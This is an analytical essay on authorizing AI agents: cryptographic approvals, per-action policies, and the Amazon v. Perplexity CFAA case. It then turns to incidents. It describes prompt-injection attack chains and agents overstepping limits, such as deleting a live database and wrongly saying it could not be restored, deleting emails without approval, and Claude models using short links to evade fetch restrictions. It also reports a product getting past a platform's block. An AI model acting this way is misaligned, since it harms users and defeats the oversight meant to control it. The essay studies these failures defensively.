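Here H is a hash function, ∥ means joining pieces of data, and the label is fixed text that stops anyone from reusing the signature for another purpose. If an attacker changes record 1187 to record 2050 after Dana approves, the custodian calculates a different *β* and the signature no longer matches. Even an assistant entirely under an attacker's control can only propose actions.

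Dana can approve a list of 50 merges with one signature, or give a standing grant that allows repeated actions of a described kind until it expires. Yu and colleagues suggest standing grants for low-risk, repetitive work such as reading an inbox. But a broad standing grant gives up much of the protection. If Dana approved "send email from my account" for a week, the custodian would send the stranger's email too.

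Yu and colleagues support SUDP mainly with mathematical proofs. They define seven security properties and prove that the protocol has six of them under standard cryptographic assumptions. The seventh, keeping a secret safe from someone who can read the custodian's memory while it works, needs special hardware. In their test, a complete call through SUDP took 1.21 milliseconds, compared with 0.45 for a direct call. The test simulated the user's device in software, so it leaves out the seconds a person spends reading and approving. They don't report how many attacks SUDP stops on a benchmark or how many tasks agents complete with it.

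The proofs also depend on conditions that an actual product might not meet. The description must include everything that affects the result, and Dana's device must display all of it accurately. If the device showed only the numbers of the two Ortega records, her signature would prove that she approved merging those two records, but not that she knew they might belong to a father and his son.

The operator needn't change its software, because the custodian uses whatever credential the software already accepts. But someone has to run the custodian, and Dana and her employer have to trust it. If the agent provider ran it on the same system as the assistant, a single break-in might expose both.

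### Where the rules come from

With each of these methods, someone has to decide what the agent may do. *Contextual Agent Security* (Bagdasaryan, 2025) gives the example of deleting an email, which may be right or wrong depending on the message, the user's goal and whether the account is for work or personal use. A single rule written in advance for every situation would be too strict or too loose.

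Organisations can start from the access rights they already have. Ibrahim and Li think it is unrealistic to list every action an agent may take, and would limit which resources it can reach. Dana's employer already records which customers are hers, so the ownership rule in her policy is easy to write, but the software has no similar record of whether the Ortegas are one man.

An employer could also set permanent rules for every task. Progent lets organisations, developers and users each contribute rules, and ranks the rules by priority. If Dana's employer forbids exports, neither Dana nor the model that drafts the rules for her task can override the ban.

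The remaining rules have to come from Dana's request, and a model that derives them can get them wrong. It might take the customers "affected" to mean everyone whose records are merged, or only those whose phone number changes, and the two readings produce different lists of permitted recipients. The check then enforces whichever reading the policy contains. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous request can lead Progent to allow more than the task needs. The benchmarks provide little evidence about this problem because they count successful attacks, not misunderstood requests.

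Plans also change as the agent works. Zhou and Zhang note that an agent may discover which resources it needs only after seeing intermediate results, so its initial permissions have to leave room to explore. Dana's assistant might find that a third of her duplicates match a record that belongs to a colleague, and her policy forbids those merges. Either the assistant leaves them unfinished or somebody widens the policy, and MiniScope and Progent both normally prompt the user to decide. The protection then depends on whether Dana reads the request before agreeing.

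A permission can also become outdated. Dana might approve an email at ten o'clock, the customer might ask the company at eleven to stop writing, and the queued message might go out at noon. Zhou and Zhang list changed contacts and withdrawn approvals among the reasons for checking permission both when the agent requests an action and when the action takes effect.

### Harm from a series of permitted steps

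A patient attacker could defeat Dana's policy without breaking any of its rules. The attacker fills in the contact form under Ruth Adler's name, with Ruth's real postal address and the attacker's own email address. The software creates a new contact and assigns it to Dana. Her assistant finds an apparent duplicate and merges it with the real record. The attacker's email address is now among the known addresses, so the assistant may send the attacker a message about Ruth's account.

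The policy correctly allowed every call, but it still failed because the merge changed which emails the email rule would allow. CaMeL's labels might catch this, since the address came from a public form. Dana's policy could also require an address to have been on the older record for at least 30 days, but that would block emails to many customers who really had changed address.

Sinha and Zaharia, writing on the blog of the software company Databricks, describe a similar attack. A hidden instruction gets an agent to steal data through a series of ordinary steps, each of which it has permission to take. The agent reads one document, then another, writes a summary and sends it out. Their defence keeps a running risk score for the session and blocks outgoing messages once the agent has read too much sensitive material. They show that it can stop one attack, but not how often it would interrupt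 legitimate work. A sales manager's assistant, for example, may need to read sensitive records all morning before sending anything.

*CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each call from keeping an agent to least privilege over its whole run. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and named limits on the combined effect of many actions as one of the main unsolved problems. Zhou and Zhang describe several systems that check a call against earlier ones, but these work only when the monitor has seen the earlier calls. If the assistant reads records in the customer software and sends a summary of them from Dana's mailbox, which another company runs, neither operator sees the whole sequence.

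The agent provider might see it, because the assistant's calls to both services pass through the provider's systems. The provider could then enforce limits that no single operator can. But the operators would have to trust the provider to do so, and it has a commercial interest in an assistant that rarely refuses.

### The operator's own assistant

The same reasoning applies whoever made the agent. If the maker of Dana's software adds a built-in assistant, it will read the same comments box and may obey the same note or misjudge the same pair of Ortegas. Dana's policy would apply to it unchanged. Microsoft (2026) gives similar advice about the agents that organisations run themselves, warning that an agent without its own managed identity and narrow permissions may read or change more than anyone intended.

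The operator has some advantages with its own assistant, because it can build the checks directly into the functions the assistant uses and knows which fields contain text from outsiders. But built-in assistants often skip the authorization check that outside agents must pass, and on this view that exemption is unjustified. An assistant that runs with the operator's own system permissions could do more damage than Dana's, because those permissions may cover every customer organisation's records. Hardy's compiler was also an insider, and it could overwrite the bills because Tymshare had given it access to the whole directory.

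## Whose permission the law requires

Limits on individual actions matter only if the agent is allowed in the software at all. Dana may want her assistant there while the operator wants it out. In the leading US case on such a conflict, Amazon sued Perplexity and has so far failed to use anti-hacking law to exclude an agent that Amazon's customers invited in. The appeals court's ruling depended on how Perplexity had built the agent, and the court did not decide whether a customer's permission outranks an operator's refusal.

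### Amazon v. Perplexity

Before Perplexity released its Comet browser in 2025, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, that the company's AI products were not allowed in Amazon's store. Perplexity released Comet anyway, and Comet's Assistant began shopping there. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* gives Amazon's account of what followed. On 19 August, Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past it. Amazon complained to Srinivas twice in September and sent a cease-and-desist letter on 31 October.

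Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the CFAA, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In its complaint, quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), Amazon calls Perplexity's conduct a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick".

On 9 March 2026 the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case is under way, barring Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's systems. She had indicated that it was a close call. The order also required Perplexity to delete the customer data its agent had collected there, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Perplexity appealed the next day, and the appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

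On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, set the injunction aside. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the agent "uniquely reckless". The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon would normally have 90 days from that refusal, until 9 December, to ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

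The lawsuit went back to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something that evidence from its own servers contradicted.

### "Access" and "without authorization"

To win under the part of the CFAA at issue, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization or beyond its authorization, and obtained information by doing so. It must also show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. The law originally covered only government computers and those holding national security or financial data, but it now covers almost any computer connected to the internet.

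This provision of the CFAA covers obtaining information, so it does not fit write access well. In Judge Chesney's view, Comet obtained information when it read customers' account pages and sent the contents to Perplexity, whether or not it also placed an order. Another part of the CFAA covers damage to data and would better suit a case against an agent that damaged a customer database.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court explained "access" as entering a computer system or part of it, such as a file or database. A person who enters without permission acts "without authorization", while a person who may enter but takes information from an area that is off limits "exceeds authorized access". Van Buren, a police officer, took money to look up a number plate in a database he was entitled to use. The Court held that his improper purpose did not make the search a crime under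 the CFAA. By the same reasoning, Dana probably commits no computer crime if she gives her assistant a foolish instruction about records she may edit.

These definitions don't specify whose permission counts when the user agrees but the operator refuses. Judge Chesney relied on the Ninth Circuit's 2016 decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* to answer that question. Power Ventures ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. It rewarded users for inviting friends and, with the users' agreement, caused messages promoting the site to go out through Facebook. Power continued after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

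The appeals court accepted that Power Ventures might at first have reasonably thought the users' consent was enough, but held that it broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) by continuing after Facebook's cease-and-desist letter. The judges compared this to a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank carrying a shotgun. The bank may throw him out even though the friend agreed to let him use the box.

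According to the law firm Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Judge Chesney extended this principle to AI agents. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She also counted as part of Amazon's losses the hours its employees had spent building tools to block Comet. If such hours count, almost any operator that tries hard to shut an agent out will reach $5,000 in losses. The appeals court did not rule on this point.

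### Why the appeals court disagreed

Judge Milan Smith, writing for the appeals court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), concluded that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. He therefore did not decide the question of authorization.

He first accepted, relying mainly on the Electronic Frontier Foundation's brief, that only the user's browser contacts Amazon's servers.

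Amazon argued that Perplexity still accessed its servers through the Assistant. Smith first ruled out the Assistant as the one accessing them, because the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which includes companies and individuals but not software. He then held that the user accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but this did not "by themselves" amount to entering Amazon's servers. The California law defines access more broadly, but it also depends on which person gains or causes the access, so Amazon's claim under it was likely to fail too.

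The least convincing step is the choice between the user and Perplexity. If the Assistant is a tool rather than a person, someone must be using it, but that doesn't show who. At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung had suggested a different analogy, quoted in Stockopedia, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in. He added that much of the case "turns on the proper analogy". Smith rejects Tung's analogy mainly because of the route the traffic takes, which a company can change by moving software from one computer to another.

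Smith also says fairly little about *Power Ventures*. He points out that the court in that case assumed Power had accessed Facebook's computers and discussed only whether it had permission, which is a fair reason not to treat the case as a ruling on what "access" means. But he acknowledges that the earlier opinion implied Power had entered Facebook's servers, and he doesn't explain in detail why sending instructions through a user's browser should be so different. He also doesn't adopt Perplexity's own distinction, that Power had taken other people's private information.

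His conclusion has stronger support in the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. "Access" could reasonably include or exclude what Perplexity did. Smith doubted that Congress had intended the broader reading, which could also have put Comet's users at risk.

The ruling is also provisional. The judges estimated Amazon's chance of winning on the evidence so far, and they found its evidence of harm weak. In its letter, for example, Amazon had complained that Comet didn't let customers add items to an existing delivery. In court, Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, which Smith considered too abstract. Only one of the security risks described by Amazon's expert involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Better evidence could change this part of the decision without any change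 in the law.

### The same assistant built in three ways

Smith wrote that the court was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". He left open whether a company that exercised more control over its agent might be the one gaining access, and he left *Power Ventures* in place. In the Ninth Circuit, therefore, an operator's explicit refusal still outweighs the user's permission if the agent provider itself enters the operator's computers. Whether the provider does so may depend on where the agent runs.

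Suppose first that Dana's assistant runs in a browser on her own laptop, as Comet does. The operator receives requests only from her machine, so on the Ninth Circuit's reasoning Dana is the one accessing the customer records. If so, and if her login covers those records, her employer may have a complaint about company rules but no claim under the CFAA. In the *Nosal* case, an employee could not authorize outsiders whom her firm had excluded, but those outsiders had entered the firm's system themselves.

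Even with this design, if Dana asked for one merge and the provider's servers then ran jobs they had selected in her browser for a week, it would be hard to call her the one doing the accessing. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on the ruling on Technology & Marketing Law Blog, thinks a provider that helps its users enough will at some point cross an "undefined and currently invisible line" and become responsible. To find that line, a court would probably need to know who chose the task, who could stop it, and whether the provider had its own reasons for any of the steps.

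The provider could instead run the browser on its own computers, so that the merging continues after Dana closes her laptop. She would log in there or hand over her password, and the provider's machines would contact the operator's servers directly. Perplexity succeeded mainly because its agent worked through the user's computer, which would no longer be true here. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* warns that agents that don't use the user's computer as a relay carry more risk. It describes *Power Ventures* as a case of this kind, in which the company's own systems acted on Facebook without going through a user's machine.

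The provider could still argue that it only rents Dana a browser and that she decides what the browser does. It could draw on *Cablevision*, a copyright case Goldman mentions, in which the court held that customers made the copies when they pressed a button to record television programmes on the company's equipment. Dana's instructions and the effect on the records are the same wherever the browser runs. But the provider of a cloud browser may hold a live login that it can use while she is asleep, which gives it more control than Perplexity appeared to have over a browser on a user's own computer.

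In the third design, the provider's server calls the software's API directly with an access token, so a court would probably find that the provider accesses the operator's computers. The provider would have a stronger argument that it was authorized, though, because the operator issued the token after showing Dana a consent page. The operator has agreed to some access, at least until it revokes the token or bans the application. A provider that kept calling the API after a ban, perhaps with a key that another user had copied from her settings, would be in much the same position as Power Ventures.

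A valid token doesn't settle every dispute about authorization. SAP, for example, bans outside agents from calling its APIs except by routes it has endorsed. If an agent used an ordinary token to call them another way, SAP could argue that the agent had entered an area closed to it. The agent's provider could reply that the server accepted the token, and that breaking a written policy is a matter for contract law. *Van Buren* did not decide whether such limits must be built into the software or can appear only in a policy. The provider's argument seems stronger given the rule of lenity, but relying on it would be risky.

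This gives agent providers an incentive to run their agents in the user's browser, even though the operator can limit and trace an agent much more easily if it calls the API with its own credential. The provider of an agent that uses its own credential has a weaker claim that only the user gained access. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, advises providers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their tools use, which is sensible after the August ruling.

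### Keeping agents out without the CFAA

In a footnote, Smith says that Amazon may still regulate access through the terms of service that its customers accept. The law firm Ropes & Gray recalls that LinkedIn succeeded with this approach against hiQ, a company that copied public profiles from LinkedIn's site. The Ninth Circuit held that copying public data was not access without authorization under the CFAA, but the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction.

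A contract binds only those who agree to it, and Amazon's customers clearly have agreed to its terms. Amazon could close the account of a customer who uses a forbidden agent, or in principle sue her, but few shops want to sue their customers. A claim against the agent provider is harder unless the provider has also accepted the terms. If it hasn't, Amazon might argue tortious interference, which roughly means knowingly getting someone else to break a contract. At work, the relevant contract is usually between the operator and the employer, so Dana's employer could be in breach because of an assistant it didn't know about.

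Goldman worries that if every website can set binding rules on agents, people may break contracts without realising it unless they check the terms of each service they visit. But he notes that Amazon made its wishes very clear, and that operators need some legal power to repel hostile visitors. He expects operators to claim more power than they need.

An operator could also sue for trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's movable property, here the operator's servers. In California this is difficult without harm to the system. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the state's supreme court rejected Intel's claim against a former employee who had emailed thousands of its staff, because the messages hadn't damaged or slowed its computers. An agent might meet that test if it makes enough requests to slow the software for other customers, but probably not if it places a single order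 or merges two records on a server with plenty of spare capacity.

Wilson Sonsini mentions another law that might apply, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on bypassing technical protections. Amazon's claim that Perplexity got past its barrier within a day would be relevant. But the ban covers barriers around copyrighted works, so Amazon would have to show that its barrier protected such works.

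Operators can also block an agent without going to court. In September 2026, Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from its new AI assistant, Muse. Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a message saying an unauthorized agent violated the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. According to Constantin, Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents as well.

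The August ruling doesn't prevent any of this. Smith held that Perplexity had probably not broken the CFAA, but the opinion doesn't require Amazon to serve an agent. So in practice an operator may exclude any agent it can recognise, and the law matters most when the agent's provider gets around the block.

### What would settle the question

The amended complaint could settle the narrower dispute about Perplexity. If Amazon proves that Perplexity's servers contacted its own, or that Perplexity controlled the Assistant much more closely than the appeals judges believed, Perplexity could no longer rely on the August ruling. Server logs should make the first point fairly easy to check. Proving the second would require evidence of where individual instructions came from, such as whether a user's request explains each page the Assistant opened.

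Even a final judgment on those points might not settle whose permission counts. A court would need a case in which it is clear that the agent provider does the accessing, the user consents, and the operator refuses. One example would be an agent that runs in a cloud browser and continues after the operator sends a cease-and-desist letter. The judges would then have to follow *Power Ventures* or explain why a user's agent should be treated differently. The Supreme Court could also reconsider *Power Ventures*.

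Statutes don't always specify whose permission is required. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person's access is unauthorized if they are not entitled to control that kind of access and don't have consent from someone who is. A court must still decide whether the account holder, the operator or both are entitled to control access by an agent.

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, which has applied since 2018, is much clearer about bank accounts. A customer can authorize a licensed company to start a payment from her account online, and the bank must allow it even without a contract with that company. The company must identify itself to the bank each time and may not change the amount or the payee. The bank can refuse only for objective, documented reasons connected with fraud or unauthorized access, and must report the refusal to its regulator.

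The user's permission prevails under these rules only if the company acting for the user has a licence and identifies itself, and the bank keeps a limited right to object. Such rules are easier to write for payments than for customer records, because a payment has one amount and one payee, and a regulator already supervises the banks. Ropes & Gray sees growing interest in US legislation on AI agents. A law on the European model would need to specify who licenses agent providers and who decides whether an operator's reasons for refusing one are good enough.

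## How agents with valid permission have done the wrong thing

A licence or an access token establishes that an agent may enter an account, but it is a much poorer guide to what the agent will do there. In 2025 and 2026, agents that had the necessary permissions deleted a live database, posted a man's bank balances where his colleagues could read them, and promised a sponsorship fee that the user couldn't pay. Some of these agents made a mistake, while others went past a limit that was blocking their task. Hostile text is another possible cause, but most of the evidence comes from tests.

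### Plain error

Shane Mac, a technology founder and investor, had connected his bank account to Grok Bot, an "AI teammate" from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. The bot could also post in his company's Slack. In October 2026, Mac wrote on X that it had posted his personal bank balances in the company's executive Slack channel under his name. The post, a "monthly financial audit", also itemised his spending on a home gym in a barn. *Man Says He Was Mortified* (Tangermann, 2026) reproduces the exchange that followed, in which the bot replied that it would check the channel and delete the post if it was still up, though deletion would not help with anyone who had already read it.

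There are two published explanations for the leak. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, reports that Mac's agents shared one cloud computer. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), a short Ukrainian news item, attributes the leak to a mix-up over the names of chats. Both may be right. If an agent that reads bank statements runs on the same machine as one that posts in the company Slack, confusing one chat name with another is enough to put private data in a work channel. Slack could check only that Mac's account had permission to post in that channel.

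In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who invests in software companies, was building an application on Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code for its users. The agent deleted the application's live database, although Lemkin had told it to change nothing without his permission. It then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. *When AI goes wrong*, an article by the investment firm Boldstart, quotes Replit's chief executive apologising and saying that backups allowed a "one-click restore". The agent had needed write access to a test copy, but it could also write to the live database, and Lemkin complained that any such service should keep the two separate. Replit ran both the software and the agent, so this was an insider's mistake, like the overwritten bills at Tymshare.

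Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave her agent, OpenClaw, far more permission than her request called for. OpenClaw is an open-source program that connects a language model to a person's messages, files and other software. On 23 February 2026 she asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she agreed. It started deleting emails anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the same set-up had worked properly for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger, and the program seems to have lost the instruction to wait when it condensed everything to fit the model's working memory.

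An agent needs only read permission to suggest deletions. If Yue had given it read-only access to her mailbox and allowed it to delete only after she had seen its suggestions, the lost instruction would have done no harm. The trial on a small inbox was also a weak test of how the agent would handle a large one. Dana could have the same problem if she tried her assistant on 20 records before giving it 400.

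Watching the agent is not much protection either. The accountants' institute ICAEW describes how Jeremy Crane, a company founder, was monitoring an agent in the programming tool Cursor when it deleted his company's data, and he could not stop it. The agent's standing instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent replied that it had violated every principle it had been given.

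An agent's explanation of its own mistake is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible account whether or not it is true. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, describes an investor, Matt Smith, who received 72 eggs he hadn't asked for after checking out a cart that his agent had filled. The agent first suggested that it had misread the line for eggs on his shopping list. When Smith pointed out that the list had no such line, the agent wrote that it had added the eggs without any reason. Yue's agent claimed to remember her instruction, which fits badly with the theory that it had lost the instruction. Anyone investigating an incident should therefore trust the record of the agent's calls over its explanation.

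An agent can also do damage by giving bad advice. In March 2026, an engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to work through a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent's part was to write a forum post, but sensitive data ended up open to people who weren't authorized to see it. Landymore's *Panic Stations* attributes this to a mixture of AI error and "a game of telephone".

### Working around restrictions

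Nobody wanted a mistake like the one with the eggs. In other cases, the agent pursued what its user wanted but used a method the user had ruled out or never considered.

A man called Heyneman asked his agent to get him a speaking slot at an event. While he slept, it texted people connected with the event and made a deal with a businessman in Switzerland. The Star (2026) reports that the agent agreed, against his original instructions, to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship, which he couldn't afford. A spending limit on his bank card would not have stopped the agent from making this promise, because it only needed permission to send messages. Dana's assistant could likewise offer an annoyed customer a refund in an email.

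*He Just Wanted a Gym Reservation* (Tiarsmith, 2026) describes a user named Andrew whose assistant took a shortcut he had never approved to get him into a gym class. This seems to be the Australian Signals Directorate's case, in which another customer lost a place on the waiting list. TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class* gives the request as "move me to the top of the list", which specifies a result but not a method. A person would probably understand not to remove a stranger from the list.

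Anthropic has reported similar behaviour by its own Claude models. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of action on real websites and servers:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in Claude's tool for fetching web pages
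- submitting a sensitive form when it should not have

*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) adds that the server belonged to a university and the unpaid fee was for a state agency's database. The report doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they happened.

These models weren't working in a customer's account, so the cases are only indirect evidence about an assistant like Dana's. They do suggest that a capable model may treat a barrier as one more technical problem to solve to finish its task. The short links also show a risk of relying on fixed rules. A short link leads to a different address from the one it displays, so a rule that checks only the displayed address can let through a page it should block.

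Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page had a form that the Philadelphia police use to collect tips about unsolved murders. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Claude wrote, "I may have information regarding this case", and sent the form. Claude didn't bypass any restriction, since the form accepts tips from anyone and the exercise called for acting on whatever page came up. Whoever designed the exercise should have kept the model from submitting forms on real sites.

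CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the false tip. Part of the delay came from the order in which Anthropic searched its transcripts, the records of what a model read and did. Rijo explains that the review began in July with cybersecurity tests, then widened to other runs with possible internet access, and that Anthropic looked for severe cases before lesser ones. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably didn't mislead any detectives, but the police called the two months it took to detect and report it "unacceptable".

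Anthropic considers the impact of the cases it has found minimal, but it has cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It says the new tooling blocked every case in the report. Its engineers could check the tooling against those same cases, so this is fairly weak evidence that it would block others.

### Hostile text

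These incidents all happened without an attacker. An attacker's chance of success depends on how well they know the model, how many attempts they can make and which safeguards are running, so a success rate reported without those details means very little.

Tests that NIST published in January 2025 show how much an attack's success depends on the attacker. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and new attacks that the testers developed against the same agent raised the success rate to 81%. An operator that had seen only the first result would have thought the product was fairly safe.

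NIST also repeated attacks, and the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed, so some of the harmful tasks must have failed nearly every time while others worked right away. Repetition matters more when a single attempt is unlikely to work. If a note has a 1% chance of misleading an agent, 100 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A stranger can send Dana's company 100 notes through its contact form in an afternoon, unless the operator limits submissions.

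Anthropic (2025) tested how well Claude Opus 4 resisted attacks while using a computer, and reported the results in the model's system card, or safety report. The model resisted 71% of attacks on its own and 89% with Anthropic's other defences switched on. Those defences cut the number of successful attacks by more than half, but about one in nine attacks still succeeded.

Developers have since replaced both models, so these rates shouldn't be used to estimate the risk from an assistant Dana might connect today. She or her employer should ask for a rate for the current model from testers who adapted their attacks to it, along with the number of attempts and the safeguards in place.

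Fixed safeguards also need scrutiny. Claude's chat service can read private material, such as memories of earlier chats, and can open web pages that strangers wrote. To keep a hostile page from extracting the private material, Anthropic restricted the fetching tool to exact addresses that the user had typed or the search tool had returned. Willison (2026), a programmer who had admired this design, reported in July that the researcher Ayush Paul had found a flaw in it.

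### Which remedies would have helped

The table applies the four views to the main cases and to an injected note like one that could reach Dana's assistant. A "no" means the measure probably would not have prevented the harm, even if it had other benefits.

| Case | The user's permission | The operator's agreement | An identity for the agent | Limits on each action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac's bank balances | No, he had connected both services | Only by keeping the bot out of Slack | No, but colleagues would see that a bot had posted | Yes, if a rule kept bank data out of work channels |
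| Lemkin's database | No, he had refused any changes | No, Replit was the operator and supplied the agent | No | Yes, by denying writes to live data |
| Yue's inbox | Only if she had granted less | No | No, but it could make remote shutdown easier | Yes, with permission only to read |
| Heyneman's sponsorship | No, the agent broke his instructions | No | Perhaps, if the other side had asked for proof of authority | Only by restricting what messages could promise |
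| Gym waiting list | No, the other customer never agreed | Yes, if agents could use only safe booking functions | No, but it would help trace the change | Yes, if members could alter only their own places |
| False police tip | No, there was no user | Yes, if the site excluded agents and could detect them | No, but the police could have traced it in July | Yes, by blocking form submissions |
| Injected note in Dana's records | No, the agent would use her permission | Partly, by offering only narrow functions | No, the right agent would send the wrong email | Yes, if a rule fixed the recipients |

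The user's permission was a poor safeguard in these cases because it had either already been given or made no difference. Mac had agreed to both connections, and Lemkin's and Heyneman's agents disregarded their instructions. Supporters of relying on permission could reasonably reply that users should grant less access, as Yue might have, but the protection would then come from limiting access rather than from the user's consent.

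Requiring an operator's agreement would have kept out some badly built agents, but it helps less when the person deciding is also the one taking the risk. Mac ran his company, so he could presumably have approved the bot for the company's Slack himself. Replit had every opportunity to inspect its own agent and still let it reach live data.

Giving the agents their own identities wouldn't have prevented much either, but it could have made some of these episodes much shorter. If the tip had carried a verifiable signature from Anthropic, the police could have called the company in July instead of waiting for it to find the right transcript. Slack could have shown Mac's colleagues that the bot wrote the post, which might have led them to suspect a mistake.

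Limits on actions look most effective, partly because the right rule is easy to write after the accident. A careful operator should have had some of the rules in that column anyway. For example, members shouldn't be able to remove each other from a waiting list, and an agent building an application doesn't need to write to live data. Keeping bank data out of a work channel is harder, because someone has to foresee that the data might end up there. For Heyneman's sponsorship, the only practical rule may be to have a person read every message that could commit him to something.

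Lemkin got his data back because Replit had a backup, not because of any of the four views. The backup would have worked just as well if he had deleted the database himself.

### What the cases leave uncounted

Mac, Lemkin, Yue and Smith all work in technology or invest in it, and all told their stories on X. Each noticed the mistake, found it striking and had an audience. People don't post about mistakes they haven't noticed, such as an agent having wrongly merged two customer records, or about the thousands of records an agent merged correctly. The public cases therefore show that certain failures can happen, but we can't calculate how often without knowing how many changes agents made in total.

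Collections of incidents have the same difficulty, and each has its own rules about what to include. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of OpenClaw agents over three weeks in February 2026, presents sixteen case studies and labels eight of them harmful. The researchers chose informative cases, so these figures don't mean that OpenClaw causes harm half the time. The OECD's incident monitor classes a flaw in Slack's built-in AI as a hazard rather than an incident because Slack fixed it before any documented damage (*Slack AI Vulnerability Exposes Private Channel Data*, 2024). The distinction is sensible, but a count of incidents alone would leave out a flaw that attackers could have used.

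Two sets of tests give rates for how often agents took unauthorised actions. In October 2026, researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found that agents exceeded the authority their users had granted in 19.2% of thousands of test runs, SmarterArticles reports. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, about 21%. The similarity between the two rates is largely a coincidence, since the researchers counted different things under different conditions.

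Another Anthropic investigation, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), shows how much an incident rate depends on which transcripts are counted. It examined four incidents in which Claude models entered real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents, or one per 47,000. A later search covered about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work and found the same three and one more, or one per 120 million. Most of the added transcripts came from work in which such a break-in was unlikely or impossible, so the lower rate doesn't show that Claude became safer.

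The failure rate also depends on whether one counts responses or whole jobs. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, says the company's monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single response, and an agent working through Dana's records might produce 400 of them. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and the responses were independent, about 4% of such jobs would include at least one circumvention. The true figure could be far lower, because 0.01% is an upper limit.

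The same summary gives some reason for optimism about plain errors. On one of Anthropic's tests for destructive actions, Mythos Preview failed 0.8% of the time, compared with 25.0% for the older Opus 4.5. On another, in which researchers had already written the beginning of the model's response, it behaved destructively in 18% to 25% of cases, compared with 40% to 48% for Opus 4.6. A current model may therefore be less likely to cause an accident like those of 2025 in the same position. But Mythos Preview's failure rate was more than twenty times higher on the second test, and neither test was a random sample of what users ask for. Tests of hostile text have a similar limitation, because the testers choose the attacks and nobody knows how often criminals try comparable ones.

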